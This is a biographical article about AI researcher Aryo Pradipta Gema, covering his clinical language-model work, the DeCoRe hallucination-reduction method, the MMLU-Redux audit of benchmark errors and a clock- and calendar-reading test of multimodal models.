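# Aryo Pradipta Gema: from clinical language processing at Edinburgh to AI safety research

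## Who is Aryo Pradipta Gema, and what has his career been?

Aryo Pradipta Gema is an Indonesian computer scientist who studies how large language models go wrong. A large language model (LLM), such as the kind behind ChatGPT, is a program that has learned from large amounts of text to predict the next piece of text. Gema began his doctoral training in biomedical AI at the University of Edinburgh in September 2022. In March 2025, while still a student there, he became a fellow in an AI safety programme at Anthropic, the San Francisco company that develops the Claude models. AI safety researchers try to prevent AI systems from doing harm, whether people misuse them or the systems themselves misbehave.

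He is known mainly for two pieces of work. In 2024 he and his colleagues checked by hand part of MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, and found errors in it. Developers use benchmark scores to compare their models, so errors in the answer key make the comparison less reliable. He is also first author of *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025), which describes tasks on which reasoning models, LLMs trained to write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, gave worse answers when they reasoned for longer. These tasks are exceptions, since reasoning models generally perform better when they have more room to think, as Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) note in *The Hot Mess of AI*, a later paper from the same fellowship.

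### Jakarta and Paris, 2014 to 2022

Gema studied computer science at Bina Nusantara University in Jakarta from September 2014 to August 2018 and graduated magna cum laude. His personal page also lists the Binusian Award, which the university gives to its highest-achieving graduate.

His first research was on argumentation mining, which means writing programs to find the claims in a text and the reasons offered for them. He joined a placement programme for undergraduate researchers in March 2017 and became lead researcher of the student team. *CV Aryo Gema* lists a 2017 paper, with him as first author, that used a "siamese" network to recognise how one part of a persuasive essay's argument relates to another. This method passes two pieces of text through the same neural network and compares the results. A companion paper from the same year dealt with arguments that lack sufficient support.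 Gema was also a competitive debater in those years, and won the novice category of an Indonesian university tournament in 2015.

He had paid work during much of his degree, first as a software developer and then, from September 2017, as a data scientist at Julo, a financial technology start-up in Jakarta. There he built models that graded individuals' creditworthiness and models that recognised and processed text.

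In October 2018 he moved to Paris to join Riminder, a recruitment start-up that later became HrFlow, where he worked on matching job-seekers' profiles to vacancies. He says a new approach he developed improved the matching model by 10% on a standard measure of how well a model ranks good matches above bad ones. In February 2019 he became a staff research scientist and began supervising the research team's daily work.

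Gema's next job was his longest and his first involving biology. From October 2019 to August 2022 he worked at Epigene Labs, a Paris start-up in precision oncology, which fits cancer treatment to the molecular features of a patient's tumour. He built a pipeline to convert data from many laboratories, which came in many formats, into one form. He also contributed to pyComBat, an open-source tool that uses statistics to estimate and remove batch effects. These are differences between measurements of the same kind of sample that come from laboratory equipment or procedure rather than from the tissue. The publication index csauthors.net, on its page *Aryo Pradipta Gema*, lists the paper describing the tool, which was published in *BMC Bioinformatics* in December 2023, after he had left the company. As a senior data scientist from October 2021, he looked after more than 20 machine-learning models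 in daily use and supervised interns who were extracting biomedical concepts from text.

Gema kept up his ties with Jakarta throughout. Ten of the nineteen invited talks he lists for October 2020 to December 2024 took place at Bina Nusantara. Their topics, judging by the titles, moved from drug discovery to language models for medicine as his interests changed.

### The Edinburgh doctorate

Gema studied at Edinburgh in the UKRI Centre for Doctoral Training in Biomedical Artificial Intelligence. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI) is the British government's research funding body, and a centre for doctoral training admits a cohort of students each year and teaches them together before they specialise. The Edinburgh centre recruited 58 students between 2019 and 2024, according to the university's *About us*. Applications for Gema's intake were due by 14 January 2022, and the centre offered four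 years of stipend, fees and research budget, according to King's College London's *UKRI Centre for Doctoral Training in Biomedical AI*.

The four years follow a 1+3 format, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Programme structure*. The first year is a master's degree by research, worth 180 credits: 80 for taught modules on AI, biomedical science and responsible research, 20 for a group project and 80 for an individual one. Students who do well enough then spend three years on a PhD project, supervised jointly by an AI expert and an expert in the field of application. This explains why Gema's personal page dates his PhD from September 2022, when he entered the centre, while his CV lists a master's degree from September 2022 to August 2023 and the PhD from September 2023.

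He tried several subjects during his master's year. One project was a language model for proteins, meant to help design vaccines against SARS-CoV-2. In another, he and fellow students tested whether numerical representations of knowledge graphs, which store facts as links between things (such as a drug and the disease it treats), help predict the effects of taking several drugs at once. His master's thesis was on ways to adapt LLMs to medical text with little compute, which became his main research area.

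Clinical natural language processing, or clinical NLP, is the use of language-processing software on medical text such as doctors' notes and discharge summaries. Much of the information a hospital has about a patient exists only in this free text, and that was the starting point for Gema's project, "Knowledge-Augmented Language Models for Temporal Patient Information Modelling". In his abstract for the University of Edinburgh's 2022 cohort, he planned to teach LLMs medical knowledge by methods that need little computing power, and then to measure how much it helps if the models can look things up in outside literature. Next, he would work on getting them to explain the steps behind a prediction. Finally, he would move from single notes to all the notes in a patient's history, so that a model could take account of how the patient had changed. He wrote that existing methods fell short because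 putting so much medical knowledge into a model takes a lot of computing power, and because the models may make mistakes, which matter more when a medical decision depends on the output.

Three supervisors guided the work.

- Beatrice Alex comes from languages and computational linguistics. Her doctorate, in 2008, was on the automatic detection of English loanwords in French and German text. She co-founded the Edinburgh Clinical NLP Group and led the university's Language Technology Group, and her projects include software that reads Scottish brain-scan reports and tools to help predict adverse drug events. In May 2026 she took up a professorship in artificial intelligence at another Edinburgh university, as Heriot-Watt University's *Beatrice Alex* records.
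- Pasquale Minervini is the machine-learning specialist, a lecturer in natural language processing at Edinburgh's School of Informatics. He took his PhD at the University of Bari and was at University College London from 2017 to 2022. The interests in Underline's *Pasquale Minervini* include knowledge graphs, language models and neuro-symbolic methods, which combine neural networks with explicit logical rules.
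- Luke Daines has a part that shows mainly in the joint publications. In the CV he is a co-author of Gema's work on adapting LLMs to clinical text and on generating discharge summaries, but not of the papers on vaccines or knowledge graphs.

Gema's descriptions of his own research changed during his PhD. In his CV, where the latest entries are talks from November 2023, he named efficient adaptation of clinical LLMs and retrieval, in which a model looks up documents before it answers. By February 2025 his personal page emphasized reducing hallucinations, which are statements that a model presents as fact but that are false or unsupported by the text it was given. In January 2026 the University of Edinburgh's *Aryo Gema* (2026) placed his research "at the intersection of AI safety and AI in healthcare" and added failures of reasoning and potential misuse. He had already worried about mistakes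 in his PhD proposal, but the setting widened from hospital notes to any use in which an error could do serious harm.

The centre encouraged its students to take internships with outside partners. Gema did two, at the drug company AstraZeneca in Cambridge and at Anthropic in London, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Alumni*.

### The Anthropic fellowship

Anthropic announced its Fellows Program for AI Safety Research in December 2024, as a pilot for 10 to 15 people. It was meant mainly for mid-career technical professionals who wanted to move into safety research, but people of any background could apply. Applications for the first cohort closed on 20 January 2025. Successful applicants were to choose projects and find mentors over the following weeks, then begin work in mid-March. Gema announced his start on 24 March 2025.

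The first fellows were to work full-time for six months. In the announcement, Anthropic promised each of them $2,100 a week, or about $55,000 in total, and a shared research budget of roughly $10,000 per fellow per month for computing, human data and other costs. Anthropic mentors would suggest projects, meet the fellows every week and answer questions in between. Anthropic aimed for every fellow to finish with a safety paper as first or joint first author.

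The fellows were not Anthropic employees, and they worked from shared spaces in London and the San Francisco Bay Area rather than its offices. They ran experiments on openly available models and through the same paid interfaces that outside developers use. Papers from the programme are therefore by outside researchers whom Anthropic funded and advised, and most also have Anthropic staff as co-authors.

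The fellowship could fit within a PhD because Anthropic asked for 40 hours a week but accepted people with other commitments, such as coursework, and Edinburgh counted the time as a placement. The supervisors, Alex and Minervini, also remained involved. Both are listed on *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, according to ML Anthology's *Minervini, Pasquale*, alongside Ethan Perez and Joe Benton, two of the potential mentors named in Anthropic's announcement. A third, Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, co-wrote *The Hot Mess of AI*.

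The programme has since grown a great deal. For the May and July 2026 cohorts, Anthropic offered $3,850 a week for four months instead of six, plus about $15,000 a month for computing. Anthropic says that by the autumn of 2026 more than 200 fellows had taken part and over 65% of them had published work from the fellowship.

Anthropic has said since its first call for applicants that a fellowship does not guarantee a job. In its call for the 2026 cohorts, the company reported that over 40% of earlier fellows had received full-time offers, and later in the year it reported that over 35% of past fellows had joined its staff. Most therefore went elsewhere or returned to what they had been doing, and the figures do not show what any particular fellow did next.

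### His present position

Gema was a doctoral student at Edinburgh according to the latest firm evidence. His university profile described him as one on 16 January 2026, and his centre still listed him among its doctoral researchers in June 2026. In May 2026, the centre's *2022 cohort* alumni page on the University of Edinburgh site still showed no graduates from his intake. These lists can be out of date, and four years of uninterrupted funding from September 2022 would have ended in September 2026, so he may since have submitted his thesis or taken a post.

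The dates "2019-2027" on his university profile evidently give the lifetime of the doctoral centre, so they don't show when he will finish. They appear next to the centre's name, and the same dates are on the profile of another student in his cohort, the University of Edinburgh's *Iris Ho* (2025).

*The Hot Mess of AI*, from January 2026, lists Gema under both the Anthropic Fellows Program and the University of Edinburgh. It lists Perez and Sohl-Dickstein, who are on Anthropic's staff, under Anthropic itself. The paper does not prove that Gema was still a fellow when it came out, because a six-month fellowship starting in March 2025 would have ended around September, and researchers commonly credit the institution where they did the work even after leaving it. There is also no public evidence that he has joined Anthropic as an employee.

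*Aryo Pradipta Gema*, an entry in the online directory LLMpeople, lists him as a research engineer at Ai2, the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, and connects him with a report on Tulu 2, a family of open language models. The entry's only listed source is Gema's personal page, which doesn't include that job in his employment history.

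## What did he find about language models in medicine and their false statements?

Gema's first doctoral papers addressed the difficulty of using language models for clinical text. Privacy law keeps clinical notes out of the training data for general models, and many research groups cannot afford to retrain a large model on their own notes. In 2023 he proposed a cheaper way to adapt an open model to clinical text. Early in 2024 he helped test whether OpenAI's commercial models could write such text, classify it and correct mistakes in it. By that autumn he was working on false statements by language models in general, and had designed a method, DeCoRe, to reduce them.

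### Adapting LLaMA to hospital notes

LLaMA is an LLM that Meta released in 2023. The version Gema used has about 7 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Researchers had usually adapted a model to a new field by continuing its training on text from that field and letting every parameter change. Gema was first author of *Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning of LLaMA for the Clinical Domain* (2023), in which he, Minervini and colleagues left LLaMA's own parameters unchanged and trained small added modules called adapters.

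The adapters used an existing technique, low-rank adaptation (LoRA). Parts of a language model multiply their input by a large table of numbers, W. LoRA keeps W fixed and adds to it the product of two much smaller tables, B and A, so the model uses W + BA instead. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. If B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows, together they hold about 131,000 numbers, and training changes only those.

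The first stage was meant to teach the model how clinicians write. The team trained one adapter to predict the next word in 2.65 million notes from MIMIC-IV, a research database of anonymised hospital records from Massachusetts. About 332,000 of the notes were discharge summaries and the rest were radiology reports. The adapter had 8.4 million parameters, 0.12% of the model's total, and took less than 22 hours to train on one graphics processor. Retraining the whole model took over 49 hours on four processors and gave almost the same perplexity, 2.21 compared with 2.24 for the adapter. Perplexity is lower when a model gives the real next word a higher probability.

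In the second stage they added another adapter and trained both on five prediction tasks: whether a patient would die in hospital, how long the stay would last, whether the patient would need a ventilator for more than a week, and which diagnoses and which procedures would be recorded. They scored the models by AUROC, which measures how often a model ranks a true case above a false one, on a scale where guessing scores 50 and a perfect model scores 100.

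The two adapters together averaged 76.07, compared with 72.70 for UmlsBERT, the best of four older models trained fully on clinical notes. LLaMA with an adapter for each task but no clinical stage averaged 71.62. Adding the clinical stage raised the average to 75.13, and the second adapter added the remaining 0.94 points.

The gain came mostly from diagnoses and procedures. On ventilation, the new model scored 53.81, barely better than guessing and below UmlsBERT's 58.29. A rival system, BEEP, which looks up medical literature before it predicts, averaged 72.26 on the three tasks where a comparison was possible, against the new model's 70.03. The paper also reports a score of only 58.61 for LLaMA without adapters, but this comparison is less informative because the team had too little computing power to train more than the final layer of that version. The saving in computing power is a stronger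 result than the gain in scores.

### Can GPT-3.5 write and code discharge summaries?

When a patient leaves hospital, a clinician writes a discharge summary, and trained staff label it with codes from the International Classification of Diseases. Programs can learn to do this from past summaries, but many codes are so rare that they have few examples. In *Can GPT-3.5 Generate and Code Discharge Summaries?*, Falis, Gema and colleagues (2024) tried to add examples by generating artificial summaries with GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT. Matúš Falis proposed the study and generated the summaries. Gema, the second author, tested how well GPT-3.5 coded real notes, helped design the clinicians' evaluation and wrote the paper with Falis. Beatrice Alex was one of the two supervisors.

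MIMIC-IV's terms forbid users to share its data through online services such as GPT-3.5, so Falis gave the model only the standard descriptions of a patient's codes and asked for a matching summary. He produced 9,606 summaries aimed at 114 rare codes, and the team added them to 110,442 real ones. They trained three coding programs with and without the additions and compared them mainly by F1, which combines the share of assigned codes that are right with the share of right codes that the program finds. F1 averaged over the rare codes rose in all three programs, from 6.6 to 11.9 in one but only from 14.5 to 15.0 in another. Performance on all codes together fell slightly.

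GPT-3.5 itself was poor at assigning medical codes. On real notes, its F1 was 14.8, compared with 57.3 for the best locally trained program, and more than nine in ten of the codes it assigned were wrong. Its F1 was 48.2 on summaries it had written, where it had access to the code descriptions.

Four clinicians, who were co-authors but had no part in developing the method, rated ten artificial and ten real summaries from 1 to 5. They found the artificial ones accurate about the listed conditions, scoring them 4.5 for rare codes, slightly above the real summaries. But the artificial summaries averaged 2.2 for acceptability in clinical use, against 4.6 for the real ones. GPT-3.5 tended to copy out the whole list of diagnoses, including phrases such as "anaemia, which was unspecified", and to give impacted ear wax the same weight as a critical condition. It mentioned "a traumatic event" without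 saying what had happened. The clinicians described the results as collections of unrelated facts. They often disagreed on exact scores and could tell which summaries were artificial without being told, but these limitations don't easily explain such a wide gap in acceptability.

Falis and colleagues suggested that including real notes as examples in the prompt might help. Later evidence is mixed. *Large Language Model-Based Generation of Discharge Summaries* (2025) compared GPT-3, GPT-4 and Gemini on separate sections of the discharge summary. With one example in the prompt, Gemini's scores rose sharply for the section naming the hospital service, but several fell for the list of discharge medications.

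### Correcting errors in clinical notes

MEDIQA-CORR 2024 was a competition in which each clinical note contained either one medical error or none. A system had to decide whether there was an error, find the sentence containing it and write a correction. *Edinburgh Clinical NLP at MEDIQA-CORR 2024* (Gema, Lee et al., 2024) describes the Edinburgh entry, which came sixth. Gema and Chaeeun Lee were joint first authors.

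Their best system first used BioLinkBERT, a small biomedical model they had trained to pick out the phrase in a note most likely to be wrong. It then gave a larger OpenAI model the note, eight similar examples with short explanations, and a hint saying that a clinician had suggested looking at that phrase. The wording left the model free to ignore the hint. The team developed the prompts on GPT-3.5 to save money and used GPT-4 for the final test.

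The hint greatly improved the model's corrections but did not help it tell whether a note had an error. On the validation notes, the score that compares a correction's wording with the reference answer rose from 0.54 to 0.74, while accuracy at detecting whether a note had an error fell from 59% to 56%. On the test notes, GPT-4 scored 0.66 for its corrections, correctly judged whether there was an error in 67% of notes, and found the right sentence in 59%. The validation score of 0.74 may have been too high, because BioLinkBERT had failed almost completely on one of the two collections of notes and the team had added a quarter of that collection's validation notes to its training data.

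Many of the remaining mistakes were close to the right answer. The model wrote "antiplatelet therapy" where the answer was aspirin, and changed a malnourished patient's body mass index from 30 to 18 when the reference said 13. It also changed "pulmonary fibrosis" to another lung disease with similar early symptoms, and clinicians also find the two hard to tell apart. In a multiple-choice version of the task, moving the same option from A to B changed accuracy by more than two percentage points, although the order has no medical meaning. Gema and colleagues concluded that such models might not be ready for clinical use without human oversight. This judgement was about GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which newer models have long since overtaken.

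### From medical text to hallucination in general

Researchers commonly divide hallucinations into failures of factuality, where a statement is false about the world, and failures of faithfulness, where it departs from the text the model was given. In *The Hallucinations Leaderboard* (2024), Hong, Gema and colleagues scored 20 open models for both on 15 tasks. They found that training models to follow instructions usually made them more faithful but did not reliably make them more factual. Gema was one of several equal contributors and worked on the first version of the leaderboard and its blog post. Such rankings go out of date quickly. By December 2024, many leading models already had hallucination rates below 5% on a separate leaderboard for summaries, according to *HalluLens* (2025).

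Gema developed DeCoRe (Decoding by Contrasting Retrieval Heads) during his internship at AstraZeneca, mainly to improve faithfulness. He is first author of the paper (Gema, Jin and colleagues, 2024).

The method builds on work by Wenhao Wu and colleagues on attention heads, the components of a language model that carry information from earlier words to the place where the next word is due. They found that a small number of a model's many heads, which they named retrieval heads, do much of the copying of facts from the prompt. To find these heads, researchers hide an unrelated sentence in a long text, ask a question that only this sentence answers, and record what share of the answer each head copies. In the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, a 2024 successor to LLaMA, the top head scored 0.94, the tenth 0.44 and the fiftieth 0.09.

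Gema and colleagues then switched off the top retrieval heads by multiplying their output by zero. They tested the result on NQ-Swap, which replaces the true answer in a document with a different name and checks whether the model follows the document. Switching off ten retrieval heads lowered accuracy from 60.6% to 42.9%, while switching off ten random heads left it at about 61%. The damaged model still wrote fluently but relied less on the text it was given, which made it useful as an example of what to avoid.

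DeCoRe runs the normal and the damaged ("masked") model side by side. For each possible next word $x_t$, given the preceding words $x_{<t}$, it computes

$$p(x_t \mid x_{<t}) \propto \exp\left[(1+\alpha)\log p_{\text{base}}(x_t \mid x_{<t}) - \alpha \log p_{\text{masked}}(x_t \mid x_{<t})\right]$$

This is the same as raising the normal model's probability to the power 1 + α, dividing by the masked model's probability to the power α, and rescaling the results to add up to 1. A word becomes more likely if the normal model gives it a much higher probability than the masked model does, since the difference probably comes from the document. The number α sets the strength of the correction. In the main version, it equals the entropy of the normal model's prediction, −Σ p log p, so the correction is strongest when the model is most uncertain.

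In a made-up example, a document says that a conference took place in Oslo, but the model associates the conference with Paris. Suppose only three words are possible. The entropy of the normal model's prediction is 0.94, rounded to 1 in the table to simplify the arithmetic.

| Next word | Normal model | Masked model | Normal² ÷ masked | After rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.36 | 24% |
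| Oslo | 0.40 | 0.15 | 1.07 | 72% |
| Rome | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 4% |

The normal model alone would have written "Paris". With the correction, "Oslo" wins.

The measured gains followed the same pattern. These are scores for two sizes of Llama 3, before and after DeCoRe with the entropy setting:

| Test | 8B | 8B + DeCoRe | 70B | 70B + DeCoRe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual consistency of news summaries (XSum) | 47.6 | 66.1 | 61.3 | 65.5 |
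| Instructions that clash with a memorised phrase (MemoTrap) | 65.9 | 74.1 | 68.5 | 74.1 |
| Altered documents (NQ-Swap) | 60.6 | 66.1 | 76.1 | 79.8 |
| Instructions on form, such as length (IFEval) | 70.2 | 68.4 | 77.5 | 78.6 |
| Trivia from memory (TriviaQA) | 56.6 | 56.4 | 74.8 | 74.8 |
| Questions about obscure subjects from memory (PopQA) | 26.6 | 26.9 | 40.6 | 40.6 |

DeCoRe helped most when the answer or instruction was in the prompt, and hardly at all when the model had to remember a fact. This fits the theory, since heads that copy from the prompt should matter little for recall. Mistral and Qwen2 models of similar size to the smaller Llama also became more faithful. On TruthfulQA, a test built around popular misconceptions, the share of answers that were both true and informative rose from 45% to 53% in the smaller Llama but fell from 66% to 49% in the larger one.

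Context-aware decoding, a simpler method that contrasts the model's predictions with and without the document, did better on altered documents. With the smaller Llama, it scored 74.2, compared with 66.1 for DeCoRe. But it needs a separate document to remove, so it cannot help on tests such as MemoTrap. DeCoRe's scores may be somewhat optimistic. On MuSiQue, a test of questions that take several steps to answer, each score in the main results equals the best from ten settings for the number of heads to switch off. A user who had to choose that number in advance would probably gain less.

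### What later work has found

The survey *Beyond Tokens* (2026) includes DeCoRe among methods that reduce hallucination by changing how a model picks its words, and lists as an advantage that these methods are not tied to one model. However, DeCoRe requires access to the attention heads, which users of closed models do not have. *MaskCD* (2025) applied a similar idea to models that describe pictures, masking the heads that attend most to the image. Its main measure of invented objects fell from 50.2 to 40.6 at the best setting, but rose to 54.8 with a badly chosen threshold.

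Other researchers have questioned whether contrasts of this kind reduce hallucination as much as the scores suggest. *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs* (2026) builds on an earlier finding that the gains on POPE, a yes-or-no test about objects in pictures, were misleading. According to *CONCOR* (2026), a method can appear to help because it shifts a model's general bias towards certain answers or sends the text in a different direction. Both papers study models that handle images, so they don't refute DeCoRe's results on text, but they give good reason to repeat those experiments with tighter controls.

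Faithfulness to a document is also only useful when the document is right, and Gema and colleagues warned that people could use DeCoRe with false sources to produce more convincing misinformation. Minervini's group studied cases where a document conflicts with a model's memory. *Analysing the Residual Stream of Language Models Under Knowledge Conflicts* (Zhao, Du and colleagues, 2024), on which Gema was fourth of nine authors, showed that a simple classifier could detect such a conflict from the model's internal activity with about 90% accuracy before the model answered. Gema was fifth of nine authors on the main paper, in which Zhao, Devoto and colleagues (2024) presented SpARE, a method that can push a model towards either the document or its memory. SpARE uses a sparse autoencoder, which separates the model's internal activity into many simpler features, and adjusts the few most closely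 linked to the choice.

SpARE selects those features by ranking them and keeping the top scorers. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) improved on this general kind of selection by also including features similar to the chosen ones. Researchers were still looking for better ways to steer models through such conflicts in September 2026, when *Key Path Identification for Resolving Knowledge Conflicts via SAE-based Steering* (2026) appeared.

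## What did he show about errors in AI benchmarks?

Gema had measured his clinical models and DeCoRe against reference answers that other people had written. In 2024 he led a project to check the answers in MMLU, then one of the most widely used benchmarks. MMLU has 14,042 four-option test questions, which university students helped collect from free online sources.

The YouTube channel AI Explained had already pointed out several mistakes in MMLU in a 2023 video, and a commenter in the forum thread *Broken Benchmark MMLU* had guessed that 1–2% of the answers were mislabelled. In *Are We Done with MMLU?*, Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024) set out to count the errors systematically. They presented the paper in 2025 at NAACL, a computational linguistics conference.

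### How the team checked the questions

The first version of the study covered 3,000 questions in 30 subjects. The team later extended it to 5,700, choosing 100 at random from each of the 57 subjects, and named the labelled set MMLU-Redux. Fourteen people, all authors of the paper, checked the questions.

For each question, the annotators searched online for the original. If they found it, they looked at the answer given there, then used their own expertise to decide whether MMLU's answer was right. Otherwise they looked for evidence in textbooks or on the websites of governments and bodies such as the World Health Organization. If they were still unsure, they marked the question as needing an expert.

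They asked the same things in the same order: whether the question was clear, whether the options were clear, whether exactly one option was right, and whether that option matched MMLU's key. These checks gave five types of error.

| Type of error | How it can arise | Estimated share of MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear question | The question refers to an "equation 16" that is missing | 2.47% |
| Unclear options | A copying fault splits one option into two | 0.44% |
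| No right answer | Someone cut five options to four and dropped the right one | 0.62% |
| Several right answers | Two options mean the same thing | 1.54% |
| Wrong answer in the key | The key has a different letter from the right option | 1.42% |

In one virology question, about the name for a virus such as influenza that emerges suddenly and spreads globally, MMLU's answer was "endemic", which describes a disease constantly present in a region. The right answer, "pandemic", was the next option. Many of the virology questions with wrong answer keys were this easy, so Gema and colleagues suspected an error in copying from the textbook's quiz.

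### How many errors they found

The team estimated that 6.49% of MMLU's questions, or about 910, have an error of some kind, weighting each subject's error rate by its number of questions. The forum commenter's guess was about right for wrong answer keys alone, but unclear questions and questions with several right answers are more common.

Virology had by far the highest error rate. Of its 100 sampled questions, 57 had an error and 33 had the wrong answer in the key. Logical fallacies had 26 errors and college chemistry 25, while nine subjects had none. Professional law had only 18, but because it has 1,534 questions, it accounts for about 30% of the estimated total errors. Most of the errors in professional law were questions with several right answers.

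The paper also says that more than 9% of the checked questions were incorrect. But the counts in its table add up to 338 out of 5,700, or 5.9%, so the higher figure is probably left over from the first version, which covered fewer subjects.

### Why a few wrong keys matter

Suppose a benchmark has 100 questions and the key is wrong on six of them. The table shows how four imaginary models would do.

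| Model | Matches with the key on the 94 sound questions | Matches with the six wrong keys | Score | Truly right answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect model | 94 | 0 | 94 | 100 |
| Model A | 92 | 0 | 92 | 98 |
| Model B | 91 | 2 | 93 | 95 |
| Model that has memorised the key | 94 | 6 | 100 | 94 |

If a test's answer key has six errors, a model that answers every question correctly loses six points. A model can also score lower than one that knows less, if some of the weaker model's mistakes happen to match errors in the key. The highest score goes to a model that has memorised the key, errors included. These errors matter little when one model scores 40 and another 70. But they can produce a gap of up to six points by themselves, so a lead of one or two points between strong models is weak evidence of which is better.

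The errors in the real MMLU are less severe than in this example because most are not wrong answer keys. If a question has two right answers, a good model may still pick the one in the key. A perfect model would score about 93.5% if it lost the point on every flawed question, and about 98.6% if it lost points only on questions with wrong keys.

### Did the errors change which model came first?

Gema and colleagues tested ten leading models of the time on five subjects with many errors, scoring them first on all the questions and then only on those without errors. In virology, scores rose from 55–60% to 86–93%. Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model from Meta, went from 16th place to joint first. In college chemistry, Alibaba's Qwen2 72B fell from first to eighth.

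The changes in rank are weaker evidence than they look. The original ranks come from a leaderboard of more than 50 models, while the new ones cover only ten. The sample has only 43 sound virology questions, and the four models tied for first got one more right than those in fifth and three more than those in last place. The change in chemistry is larger, but only six questions out of 75 separate Qwen2 from the leaders. Claude 3.5 Sonnet stayed first in professional law and human sexuality.

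The paper reports that GPT-4's score in human sexuality falls from 91% to 43% when the 17 flawed questions are removed from the 100 sampled. This cannot be right as it stands. A model that misses nine of 100 questions can miss at most nine of the remaining 83, so its score could not drop below 89%. The two figures must come from different sets of answers. The comparison shows that errors in the answer key badly distorted the virology scores, but it does not settle which of the ten models was best.

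The team also compared how often models matched the answer key on sound and flawed questions. The models usually did worse on the flawed ones, but in professional law and formal logic they did about as well or better. Gema and colleagues suggested that the models might have seen these questions and their answers in training. A simpler explanation for at least part of this result is that most of the flawed questions in both subjects have several right answers, so a model can match the key without having memorised anything.

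### Could language models find the errors themselves?

Checking thousands of questions by hand is slow, so the team tested whether four models from 2024 could do it: GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 70B. Each model saw a question, its options and MMLU's answer, then labelled the item "ok" or "not ok". The main measure was F2, a score out of 100 that gives more weight to finding real errors than to avoiding false alarms.

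Claude 3 Opus did best, scoring 40.3 with labelled examples and instructions to reason step by step, and 41.9 when it was instead given five relevant paragraphs from Wikipedia. With those paragraphs it found 83% of the errors, but its F1 was only 28.7, so most of its warnings were probably false alarms. A person could have used it to list possible errors to check, but not to correct the benchmark. Much stronger models have appeared since, and these scores are little guide to how well they would do.

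### The dispute over Global-MMLU

In December 2024, Singh, Romanou and colleagues released *Global MMLU*, a version of the benchmark in 42 languages. They and their 200 annotators examined 2,850 of the original questions for cultural bias and found that 28% required knowledge of a particular culture, region or dialect. Of the questions that needed geographical knowledge, 84.9% were about North America or Europe.

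Gema argued publicly that month that Global-MMLU had carried MMLU's errors into many languages, and that MMLU needed to be fixed first. The size of the new dataset supports his first claim. It has 589,764 items, exactly 42 times MMLU's 14,042 questions, so it includes every original question in every language. At the error rate that Gema's team estimated, about 38,000 of those items would be flawed unless someone had corrected them. Singh and colleagues describe improving translations and labelling cultural content, but they don't mention correcting the answers.

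Singh and colleagues do not appear to have replied to him in public. Their paper cites MMLU-Redux among several efforts to improve MMLU and notes that all of them cover only English. In the version published in 2025, they acknowledge that their dataset keeps the original English-centred questions, but they do not list wrong answer keys among its limitations. Cohere, the AI company behind the project, announces a later release with six more languages on its *Global MMLU* product page, which does not mention corrected answers either.

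Gema's advice to repair the source first matters most for unclear questions and options, which make up about 45% of the estimated errors, because any that are rewritten in English have to be translated again. A wrong answer key is easier to fix after translation. The right option has the same letter in every language, so one correction can be applied to all 42.

The two projects also looked for different faults. Gema's team found no errors in 100 philosophy questions, while Singh and colleagues judged more than 80% of their philosophy sample to depend on cultural or regional knowledge, which can make a question a poor test for people from other places even when its answer is correct.

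### Later use and limits of MMLU-Redux

DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen team both published MMLU-Redux scores for new models in 2025. MMLU-Redux keeps MMLU's original questions and answers and adds labels and suggested corrections beside them, so each developer has to decide whether to drop a flawed question or change its answer. As a result, scores from different developers are not always comparable.

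Removing errors from a benchmark makes high scores more trustworthy, but even in 2024 some of the corrected subjects were too easy to separate the best models. GPT-4 Turbo correctly answered every error-free question on logical fallacies, and nine of the ten models scored at least 96% on those questions.

The re-annotation also has weaknesses. The team measured how well three annotators agreed in five of the subjects using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa for whether a question had an error was 1.0 in formal logic and 0.95 in college chemistry, but only 0.67 in virology and 0.64 in human sexuality. The 57% figure for virology therefore depends partly on who did the checking. Some questions also have no settled answer. For one about how corrupt political parties seemed to people in Ethiopia in 2013, the annotators found reputable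 sources that disagreed.

Gema and colleagues had not checked another 8,342 questions, and a sample of 100 is small for the largest subjects. In professional law, the true error rate could easily be seven percentage points higher or lower than the measured 18%, which would change the estimate for the whole benchmark by nearly one percentage point. They asked other researchers to contribute corrections and label the remaining questions.

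### Can AI models read clocks and calendars?

A benchmark with no errors in its answer key can still miss a weakness that none of its questions test. Gema later found, as an Anthropic fellow, that standard arithmetic benchmarks miss failures of long reasoning. Before that, in early 2025, he helped test a much simpler skill, reading clocks and calendars. *Lost in Time* (Saxena, Gema and Minervini, 2025) tested this skill in seven multimodal models, which take images as well as text. Its first author was Rohit Saxena, an Edinburgh colleague who had also worked on MMLU-Redux.

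The team showed each model 62 pictures of analogue clocks and asked for the time. Some clocks had Roman numerals, a black dial, arrow-shaped hands or no second hand. For the calendar test, they asked six questions about each of ten pictured full-year calendars, such as which weekday Christmas or the 153rd day of the year fell on.

| Model | Clocks read exactly right | Average error on clocks | Calendar questions right |
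|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 | 23% | 1 h 48 min | 32% |
| GPT-4o | 8% | 2 h 18 min | 43% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6% | 2 h 13 min | 47% |
| o1 | 5% | 2 h 13 min | 80% |
| Llama 3.2 Vision | 3% | 3 h 0 min | 12% |
| MiniCPM-V 2.6 | 3% | 3 h 5 min | 20% |
| Qwen2-VL | 0% | 3 h 6 min | 18% |

An exact match is a strict test, since a small error on one hand counts as a failure, but the models' average errors were larger than a few seconds. Random guessing on a 12-hour dial would be wrong by three hours on average, so the three open models at the bottom of the table did no better than chance. All seven models failed on clocks showing 2:00, 4:00 and 5:00, while only one failed at 12:00. Some models tended to give the same time whatever the picture showed. Removing the second hand did not help.

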